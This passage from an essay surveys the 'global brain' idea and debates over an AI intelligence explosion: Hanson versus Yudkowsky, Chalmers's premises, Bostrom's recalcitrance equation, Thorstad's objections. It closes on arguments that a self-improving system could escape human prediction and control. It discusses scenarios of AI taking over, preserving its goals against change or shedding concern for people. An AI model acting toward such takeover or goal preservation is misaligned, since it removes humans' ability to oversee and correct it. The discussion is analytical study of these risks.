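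The computer engineer Douglas Engelbart took a more practical approach. In his 1962 report on augmenting human intellect, he treated a person, together with language, tools, methods and training, as one system that engineers can improve. He wanted the researchers who built the new tools to be among the first to use them, so that each improvement would help produce the next. This feedback loop is like Good's, but it includes people. Engelbart later invented the computer mouse and, according to Heylighen, eventually turned to the "collective IQ" of organisations.

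The British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982. In *The Global Brain*, he describes the integration of human minds into "a single living system" and warns that the advances behind it have also brought humanity to the brink of disaster. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress based their case partly on a comparison of numbers. They reasoned that if a brain has ten billion neurons, a planet with almost ten billion people might be close to a similar transition. Heylighen rejects this as a coarse analogy. Most estimates now put the number of neurons nearer 100 billion, and a head count doesn't explain how or why a new level of organisation would emerge, so Heylighen set out to supply the missing mechanisms.

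### How the network would learn

Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit, is the standard example, and all of Heylighen's main mechanisms can be illustrated with it.

Links can grow stronger with use. In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would let the web learn from its readers. Suppose that many readers go from an article on coffee to one on Ethiopia, and from there to one on the region of Kaffa. The algorithm strengthens both links at each visit. Once the route is common enough, it adds a direct link from coffee to Kaffa, and the next reader saves a step. Synapses in the brain strengthen in a similar way when neurons are repeatedly active together. (Wikipedia's editors mostly add such links by hand.)

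People can also coordinate without talking, through the traces their work leaves in a shared medium. Biologists call this stigmergy, a word they coined for termites, which build on what other termites have left behind. On a wiki, for example, someone writes three sentences about a village church. A second person adds a missing date, and a third corrects the spelling. Nobody has to plan or assign the work, because contributors can see what the article still needs. The more material the site holds, the more people find to improve. If one contributor leaves, another can usually take over.

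Some problems are too complex for any one contributor. For these, Heylighen developed a theory that he calls *Challenge Propagation*. A challenge is anything that prompts an agent, human or machine, to act, such as a problem, a question or an opportunity. In the church example, the process could run as follows:

1. An editor has a photograph of an inscription that she cannot read, and passes it to a volunteer who knows the language.
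2. The volunteer transcribes the text but cannot date it, and passes that part of the problem to a historian.
3. The historian finds the date, and everyone involved benefits from the improved article.
4. The links between them grow stronger, so the next inscription is more likely to take the same route.

Heylighen describes the mathematical version, a network of agents with weighted links, in an abstract also called *The Global Brain*. A link's weight rises whenever an agent benefits from a challenge that arrives along it. Over time the network should learn which agents are good at what, although no single agent knows this. Heylighen expects the result to be a metasystem transition, the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin's term for the emergence of a higher level of control. *The Global Brain FAQ* gives the development of multicellular organisms from single cells as an earlier example.

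The evidence for the model was thin. Heylighen presented it at a summer school in 2014, and the online discussion of his talk, *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), includes a comment that the simulation seemed only to confirm that coordination brings benefits, which few people would dispute. Another participant suggested testing the theory on Wikipedia, the favourite example of Heylighen's research group, the Global Brain Institute. The model's mechanisms describe Wikipedia plausibly, but according to the reply, the institute had not yet found a way to use Wikipedia's data to confirm or refute the model.

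### Why a machine alone would not be enough

Heylighen also argued that an isolated machine could not become superintelligent. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) he replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed how AI might amplify itself to a superhuman level. Heylighen's argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence depends on rich and constant interaction with the outside world, through sensing and acting.
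2. A program that improves itself inside a closed system has no such interaction, so it cannot become superhumanly intelligent.
3. Superhuman intelligence can therefore emerge only in a distributed form, as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

The first step comes from the embodied view of cognition, which many philosophers dispute. It is least convincing for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check a proof or run a program without a body. Even if the first two steps are right, the third does not follow. A single AI system with cameras, robots, a laboratory and an Internet connection is not a brain in a vat, and its owners could give it more contact with the world than any person has. The argument better supports Ord's more modest point that even a perfect reasoner needs experiments.

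The failure of the third step makes Heylighen's optimism harder to justify. If superintelligence needed people to sense and act for it, people would keep some influence over it. That protection weakens once machines can sense and act for themselves.

### Four divine attributes

Heylighen made his boldest forecast in *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013). He accepts that an explosion in intelligence is coming but expects it to be spread across all people and artifacts. He predicts that within a few decades this network will have practical versions of four attributes that theologians ascribe to God. A sympathetic article in the Huffington Post (2014) lists the developments that are supposed to produce each attribute.

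| Attribute | What Heylighen means by it | What is supposed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve our problems | AI, online courses, a web whose content machines can interpret |
| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Connected objects, wearable computers, cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, 3D printing, connected objects |
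| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | Education, abundance, more connections between people |

The first three exaggerate real trends, and Heylighen's writings give reasons for caution about two of them. In 2011 he noted that a web organised for machines was proving much harder to build than its designers had foreseen, because users cannot agree on strict categories for everything. He also bases much of his optimism on people's ability to copy information without using it up, but omnipotence requires matter and energy, which nobody can copy.

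### Does benevolence follow from coordination?

The argument for omnibenevolence starts from the rule that useful links grow stronger and others fade. Under this rule, people should coordinate better, conflict should decline, and the network should satisfy more and more of their needs. The Huffington Post article calls this attribute the "hardest to justify with mechanisms" and relies on correlations instead: people seem to become less violent as they grow richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures.

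Better coordination is not enough for this. A link grows stronger when the receiver benefits, regardless of how it affects anyone else. Traders in stolen credit card numbers who find reliable partners strengthen their links in the same way as encyclopedia editors who find a good translator.

People may fail to cooperate even when everyone would gain from it. Heylighen himself had made this point in *Evolution, Selfishness and Cooperation* (1992), using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two fishing fleets share a lake. If both limit their catch, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one does, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. Each fleet does better by overfishing, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both overfish and end up with 1. A faster network wouldn't change this, because each fleet would still gain more by overfishing even if its captain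 could watch the other's nets on a screen.

Heylighen returned to the problem in his 2011 review, which discusses free riders, who benefit from others' efforts without contributing. One of his answers is that they do little harm on the web. A million people who read an encyclopedia without writing for it place almost no burden on its writers, who gain reputation and corrections to their work. This is largely right for shared knowledge. It doesn't apply to resources that can be used up, such as fish, or to everything on Wikipedia. An article about a disputed border can have only one opening sentence, and editors may disagree about what it should say.

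Heylighen had proposed another answer in 1995 with the social scientist Donald Campbell. They argued that in groups whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its views on the minority, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the rest, and cooperation extends to larger groups as communication spreads. But pressure to conform can enforce a cruel or mistaken rule just as well as a good one. Competition between groups is supposed to favour the good rules, but a single network spanning the planet has no rival groups, so the mechanism stops working at the global scale where Heylighen needs it.

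Heylighen also draws on the evolutionist John Stewart, who argues that even selfish rulers learn to govern well. A warlord who wants to survive among other warlords has to protect his community from attack, internal conflict and free riders. This argument too depends on the warlord having rivals and needing his people. He also needs them to be productive, but people can be productive without being happy or free.

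Another difficulty is whose happiness counts. In the 2014 discussion, one participant replied that every agent in the model has its own needs, that the network succeeds if all of them are satisfied, and that this amounts to the greatest happiness for the greatest number. But satisfying everyone can conflict with maximizing total happiness. A plan that gives nine people 2 units of benefit each and takes 10 from a tenth person raises the total by 8 but leaves the tenth person worse off. Another participant objected that values "cannot possibly be aligned in all cases" and that a global brain would have to accommodate conflict. Heylighen had been more hopeful in 2002, when he stated that the global brain would "help eliminate conflicts", as quoted in the critical essay *Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist* (2013).

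Coordination makes people better at whatever they are trying to do together. Whether everyone benefits depends on rules that protect those who would otherwise lose, and on someone to enforce them. Wikipedia has such rules, and administrators who can block users, but strengthening useful links does not produce rules or enforcers.

### How networks spread error and concentrate power

Heylighen concedes in *Return to Eden?* that the road to utopia is dangerous. Failures could cascade through a system in which everything is connected. "Psychological parasites" could spread and make people lose touch with reality. People could lose abilities through a passive, unnatural way of life, and changes that come too fast could provoke a conservative backlash. He thinks nobody can predict the exact effects, because the system is non-linear. He proposes precautions, including a "global immune system", and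 believes they can prevent the worst.

He treats these dangers as side effects of innovation, but the parasites could also come from the learning mechanism itself. At the 2014 summer school, a participant asked whether a network full of spam and unverified claims might show "collective stupidity". The reply was that a link grows stronger only if the receiver benefits, and nobody benefits from spam. This works for spam because people recognise it. But someone who receives a flattering rumour enjoys it, trusts the sender more and may never learn that it is false. The rule therefore strengthens links that seem useful to the receiver, even if the information they carry is false. Errors also spread through shared media. People build on a wrong date in an encyclopedia just as they would on a correct one, until somebody checks it.

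Reinforcement can concentrate attention even when nobody cheats. In a simple model, two equally good articles on the same subject each start with a weight of 1. Readers choose between them in proportion to their weights, and every visit adds 1 to the weight of the chosen article. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, every possible division of the readers is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that early luck alone gives one article more than 90% of them. The article's owner, if it has one, then gains a great deal of influence, and so does anyone who can change how the weights work.

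Heylighen wrote in 2011 that no individual, organisation or machine controls the network. That may be true of the whole, but a few hubs can still hold a great deal of power. One participant in the 2014 discussion acknowledged that some nodes would be essential, which weakens the claim, also made there, that self-organising networks recover easily from local damage. Another participant asked how to stop states from using the global brain to spy and create conflict, but nobody answered.

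Critics have long worried that treating society as an organism reduces individuals to cells and excuses totalitarian rule. Heylighen replies in *The Global Superorganism* that this rests on an outdated picture of organisms. Biologists now describe them as decentralised and adaptive, with an intelligence that emerges from free interactions between autonomous parts. If society worked like that, freedom and diversity could grow along with integration. But this argument does not explain what would keep such a network healthy. It also fits badly with his reliance on pressure to conform, which thwarts free riders by making minorities follow the majority.

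### Goertzel and open-ended intelligence

In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a chapter of the book in which *Return to Eden?* finally appeared, one commentator found a benevolent global brain plausible but saw no strong argument that it was likely. Individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain could flourish.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had founded a discussion group on the global brain with Heylighen, was optimistic for other reasons. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) replied to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Unlike Heylighen, Goertzel was trying to build AI with general intelligence, and he expected it to reach the human level within one or two decades. He agreed with Bostrom that such a system could probably improve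 itself to superintelligence, that its path would be very hard for people to predict, and that it would probably not keep its original goals. He disagreed that it would probably wipe people out.

Goertzel thinks Bostrom repeatedly treats what is possible as likely. A mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to people. But engineers build AI systems for human purposes and teach them in human society, so neither these systems nor their descendants are random picks. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats extinction as nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Goertzel admits that he is relying on intuition and says that the opposite intuition can't be proven either.

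Goertzel is less convincing about self-preservation. Bostrom expected that most superintelligent systems, whatever their ultimate goals, would try to preserve themselves and those goals. Goertzel answers that in a struggle between such systems, the winners might be those that make no effort to preserve either and simply build the most powerful successors they can. If so, those systems could discard kindness to people as easily as any other goal.

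Bostrom had suggested that a small, tightly controlled international project might develop superintelligence. Goertzel wanted open development by many groups, which he guessed would produce several AI systems that balance one another. He accepted that terrorists or dictators could copy the code, but thought they would progress more slowly than the international community of developers. He also proposed an "AGI Nanny", a temporary AI guardian that would police dangerous technologies. He conceded that it would be "a kind of 'police state'", and it would need concentrated power, which he hoped open development would avoid.

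Goertzel took much of his philosophy from Weinbaum and Veitas, two members of Heylighen's institute. Their paper *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it assumes an agent that already has goals and is separate from its environment. They want to know how agents and goals form. When two people argue, for example, neither can predict the outcome, and if they reach an understanding, they form a pair with commitments that neither had before. The paper's main example is evolution, which produces organisms that solve problems nobody had stated in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas regard this process of formation as intelligence in its most general sense, although they admit that the idea "can never be spoken of clearly".

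On this view, Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that makes paperclips forever is very unlikely, because a mind's goals develop along with its abilities. But the same view undermines Heylighen's forecast. His network succeeds by satisfying its agents' needs. If those needs, and even the agents themselves, keep changing, an omnibenevolent network has no fixed set of needs to satisfy. Weinbaum told Goertzel that humanity is "like an embryo with an indefinite gestation period" and that there is no single answer to what it should do. Open-ended development is also not necessarily good for those who take part in it. As its goals change, a mind could lose its concern for people as well as its interest in paperclips, and Goertzel himself calls natural selection "extremely cruel and wasteful".

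Goertzel also discusses a dilemma that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis posed for any union of people and machines. Brains use only a tiny part of the computing capacity that physics allows, so a hybrid must either hold back its machine part or become almost entirely non-human. Goertzel replies that people have not made ants obsolete, so superintelligent machines need not make people obsolete. But ants have no say in what people do, so even if the comparison holds, people could survive and have no control over the machines. Goertzel would prefer people to merge with machines gradually enough to feel that they were becoming a new kind of human, but he admits that this route "also provides no guarantees".

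## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics, 2008 to 2026

Goertzel and Bostrom both thought that a machine with human-level intelligence could probably improve itself until it became superintelligent. Critics have questioned this since at least 2008. Some doubt that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, and others doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating.

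### One project or many

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected enormous change, and disagreed mostly about where the growth would happen. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson expected engineers to copy human minds into software, and the cheap copies to transform the economy, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility that an AI could become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson describes a transition of about a decade, after which the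 world economy may double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors considering UberTool, a company with a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, and he pointed out that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

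The closest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also argued that a winner's lead tends to be large if success depends on a few crucial choices, and small if information leaks, firms share standards or competitors buy from one another.

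Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. He compared such a loop to buying one bond and spending the interest, which raises a person's income once. Reinvesting the interest makes it grow exponentially. Engineers at the chip maker Intel used computers too, but he guessed that if they received computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time of their chips would fall only from about 18 months to 17, because the engineers would still think at human speed. He then supposed that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed:

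dy/dt = e^y

Here y is the research time the engineers have experienced, and e^y is the speed of their chips. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at date C. In this model, chips six doublings ahead would immediately make the engineers 64 times as fast. Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

Yudkowsky's best evidence came from human evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. Natural selection produced this difference under roughly constant pressure, and each step doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guessed that one improvement had led to another. The ability to model other minds, for example, may have helped human ancestors model their own. The evolutionary record is reasonable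 evidence that returns do not collapse on the way up to human intelligence, but it can't show what happens above that level.

Yudkowsky also argued that self-improving AI would break with all earlier history. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved technology, but the products rarely changed the process that made them. An AI that redesigns itself would change it constantly. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he concluded that such a loop should either peter out or explode, because anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This is too strong, since in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every exponent p between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues forever without exploding. One reader also objected that if the process is too complicated to predict, as Yudkowsky admitted, he couldn't rule out a slow version. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can be unsure where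 an asteroid will go and still know that it has little chance of hitting the Earth. But he had assumed that a slow version was similarly unlikely. The same reader pointed out that people would do the early work on the AI and build its parts, which would tie it to a human pace at first.

The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes at least three leading companies that take turns having the best model, while developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) keep catching up. But these comparisons cover only what companies reveal, and UberTool planned to reveal very little. A short lead also matters more when growth is fast. A project that is twelve weeks ahead of another is 19% more capable if capability doubles every 48 weeks, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

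Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. Engelbart's tools each helped with part of the work, while a single language model can write programs, read papers and plan experiments, and so contribute to most steps of the loop. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how developers would build such systems. Hanson had emphasised copied brains, and Yudkowsky an AI that rewrites its own source code. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a more accurate prediction in 2008. He expected the code to be small and already well optimised, and the mind to consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients, so that rewriting the code would gain little.

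### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Before he debated with Heylighen, Chalmers had set out the argument in a form that made it easier to attack. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

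1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater.

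Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 1. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Still, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the method to get geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Developers have since improved language models in both ways, which supports the premise.

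Premise 3 is Good's argument, written as a chain in which each system builds a significantly better one. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the chain. The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how it could fail, in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above where it began. In an intermediate case, where the gains shrink as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations.

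Chalmers supports the thesis with one example, Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

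*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of self-improving AI by Liu, Feng and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It separates an AI agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. An agent can get steadily better at its tasks while the improver stays the same. Rising test scores are therefore weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, which requires the improver to get better too. Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*, two years after his original paper. He was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on this thesis, which he considered the most promising place to attack.

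He sorts the ways in which an explosion could fail to happen into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles.* No ability amplifies itself for long. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles.* Some ability does explode, but it brings few others with it. Programming skill might soar without any matching gain in the ability to make peace.
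- *Manifestation obstacles.* The ability exists and nobody uses it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest.

The correlation obstacle is a particular problem for anyone who hopes that superintelligence will be wise. Chalmers suggests that intelligence might correlate well with the capacity to calculate but less well with the capacity for wisdom. His partial answer is that a designer doesn't need an ability to build a system that has it, just as an unhappy designer might create happy systems. But a designer who lacks wisdom may not recognise it, and could build a system that is persuasive but not wise.

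Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is most likely to stop an intelligence explosion. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent one. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to produce one first.

### Bostrom's equation

Chalmers asked mainly whether superintelligence would come. Bostrom, in his 2014 book, was more concerned with how fast, and he summarised the answer in one equation:

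rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the design work itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. The shape of the growth then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

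| Recalcitrance as I rises | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = kI² | Infinite at a finite date |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = kI | Exponential |
| Rises as the square root of I | dI/dt = k√I | Slower than exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k | The same gain every year |

Bostrom's model of an explosion uses the top row. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These numbers follow if people alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system starts by contributing as much effort as they do.

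The argument therefore depends on whether recalcitrance falls. Bostrom's historical evidence was that computer capability, including gains from better software, had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad rejects this, citing an economic study which found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

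That conclusion doesn't follow for hardware, because the effort needed for each *doubling* rose eighteenfold, while Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement. At one doubling every two years, chips improved by a factor of about three million over the period, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many units as a doubling at the start. The effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. This leaves Thorstad's case dependent on his other criticism, that a chip with a million times as many transistors does not make a computer a million times as intelligent.

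Bostrom also described several ways recalcitrance could be low. Engineers might simplify an emulated brain so that it runs faster, give a system far more to read, such as the entire Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to cause an explosion. Language models have since learned from text on roughly the scale of a great library and become much more capable, but each body of text can provide that gain only once. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might suffice, or that a system might become able to apply general reasoning to its own improvement. Thorstad regards these two suggestions as restatements of the original hope.

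### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's general case against an explosion has five parts, starting with the burden of proof. He attacks the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Few things grow like this for long, so he assigns the claim a low prior probability and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. This objection concerns only how confident people should be that an explosion will happen, and doesn't identify anything that would prevent, delay or limit one. It is also weaker against smaller claims. For example, the prediction that AI will make research ten times as fast for a few years needs much less evidence.

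Thorstad then argues that good ideas get harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. In Thorstad's view, replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

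Thorstad is probably right that research problems get harder, but the number of artificial researchers could grow with every improvement in software or chips, while the number of human researchers grows slowly. Increasing difficulty would delay an intelligence explosion, but would prevent one only if it outpaced the growth in researchers, and whether it would has to be measured. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

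Bottlenecks are a more certain obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process can run at any speed and the last tenth can't run faster at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. In Yudkowsky's model, the uploaded engineers work at a thousand times human speed, so if chip progress stalled for ten years of their research time, the delay would last less than four calendar days. But ten years of construction work would still take ten years unless robots sped up too, as Yudkowsky assumed they would. Such a bottleneck limits the speed of an explosion without stopping it, since even a tenfold limit would let a decade of research fit into a year.

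Physical limits cap the level an explosion can reach. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce more heat as engineers pack them more densely, and new chip factories cost billions. These limits would rule out superintelligence only if they lay close to the human level, and Chalmers found it unlikely that evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound on intelligence.

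Thorstad's last objection is that computing power and intelligence are only weakly linked. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow far faster than exponentially.

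Ord points out that this result comes partly from the choice of scale, since the Elo rating in chess is itself a logarithm. It also depends partly on the method. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky discussed why a chess program needs exponentially more computing to climb the rankings, whereas people seem to climb them with linearly more study. His explanation was that the program searches through raw moves and a person searches through patterns. A better method can therefore change the relationship between input and performance, and a self-improving system is meant to find better methods. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, although this doesn't show that systems with longer horizons are proportionately better at designing AI. The objection therefore suggests that an explosion that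 relies on more computing power would take longer, but it has much less force against one that relies on better software.

### A sceptic's evidence, one year later

While Thorstad argued mostly from the history of other technologies, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued from the record of AI itself. At the end of November 2025, he counted "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. He claimed that every experiment designed to produce it had made modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled, and that people had conceived every major advance since 2023.

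Some of this still holds. In July 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reported that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. But El Louadi's claim about *every* experiment was too broad. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software, keeps improving as long as outside tests judge the results. By the end of 2026 the leading laboratories had also automated much of their own research, so people no longer did all the important work.

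El Louadi's two graphs are weaker evidence than they look. In one, the error of AI models (their "loss") falls along a smooth line, with no sudden break that might indicate self-improvement. But he calculated these errors from the growth in computing power, using a published formula, rather than plotting measured ones, so the line would have been smooth whatever the models did. The graph also covers nothing after the third quarter of 2025.

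The other graph compares spending with results. Yearly investment rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on MMLU can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. A rise from 90% to 93.6% would still remove more than a third of the remaining errors.

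He also cites OpenAI's reasoning models, whose performance he says stops improving after a few extra steps of reasoning. This evidence concerns a different loop, because thinking longer about one question may give a better answer but doesn't change the model. Liu and colleagues distinguish such refinement from lasting changes to the model or the software around it.

His broadest argument is that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. It should, a little, but Good predicted what would happen once machines could do the work of their designers, and for nearly all of those sixty years they couldn't. Similarly, nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before December 1942, because nobody had yet put enough uranium together in the right arrangement.

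### Does self-improvement need self-reference?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that current systems stall because they are below a threshold. They take the idea from von Neumann, who in the late 1940s began to study machines that build other machines. He thought that below a certain level of complexity, a machine can build only simpler machines. Above that level, it can build machines as complex as itself or more complex, and the process "can become explosive".

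Zhang and colleagues apply this to AI. A theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a computer program can obtain its own complete description and compute with it. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own operation and then modifies itself, an ability they call introspection. They suggest that a system may need this ability to keep improving itself without help. Today's language models can monitor themselves to some extent, but no evidence shows that they have complete access to their own workings, so Zhang and colleagues judge that the models are still below the threshold.

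The argument does not establish a barrier to an intelligence explosion. Kleene's theorem shows that programs which know their own code can exist, not that improvement requires one, and Zhang and colleagues call introspection only "a candidate necessary condition". Evolution improved brains without simulating anything. Engineers regularly improve language models although they can't interpret most of the weights. An AI system could do the same by changing the training program, training a successor and testing it. As a reader of *Hard Takeoff* remarked in 2008, it makes no difference whether an AI calls the better system it builds "self".

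Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, but a developer only has to judge the modification at hand, usually with a test. The evidence they collect suggests that good tests matter more than introspection. Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Models that train on too much of their own output gradually lose the variety of the original data. Outside tests can prevent much of this in programming, where code either passes or fails, but nobody has a comparable test for wisdom.

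## Why a self-improving system might escape prediction and control

Tests can show whether a new AI system writes better programs than the last one, but they are much less useful for predicting what it will do once it is more capable than its testers. Since Vinge's essay, writers have developed five arguments that people could lose the ability to predict or control such a system. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so refuting one may not refute the others.

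### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI alignment, illustrates Vinge's claim with Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

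The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could accurately predict them all could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof doesn't account for how long the prediction takes. A reader of the Arbital page pointed out that someone with pencil and paper could in principle work through Deep Blue's program line by line and predict every move correctly, though far too late to be useful.

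The proof is also limited to exact decisions, which often don't matter. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't guess a single turn, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport, because he knows his friend is trying to get there and trusts the friend to find the way.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imagined program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The opponent is equally unsure what either program will do next, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something the opponent missed, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

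Knowing a system's goal is enough to predict the outcome only if the system can steer events all the way to that goal. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper. Even a superintelligent player could not control the ball's path beyond that point by choosing how to launch it.

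An observer may also need to know what the system believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI whose known goal is the best average result for its patients. By their equations, treatment A works for 40% of patients in the training data and treatment B for 60%, so the system prefers B. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit the training data equally well:

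| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

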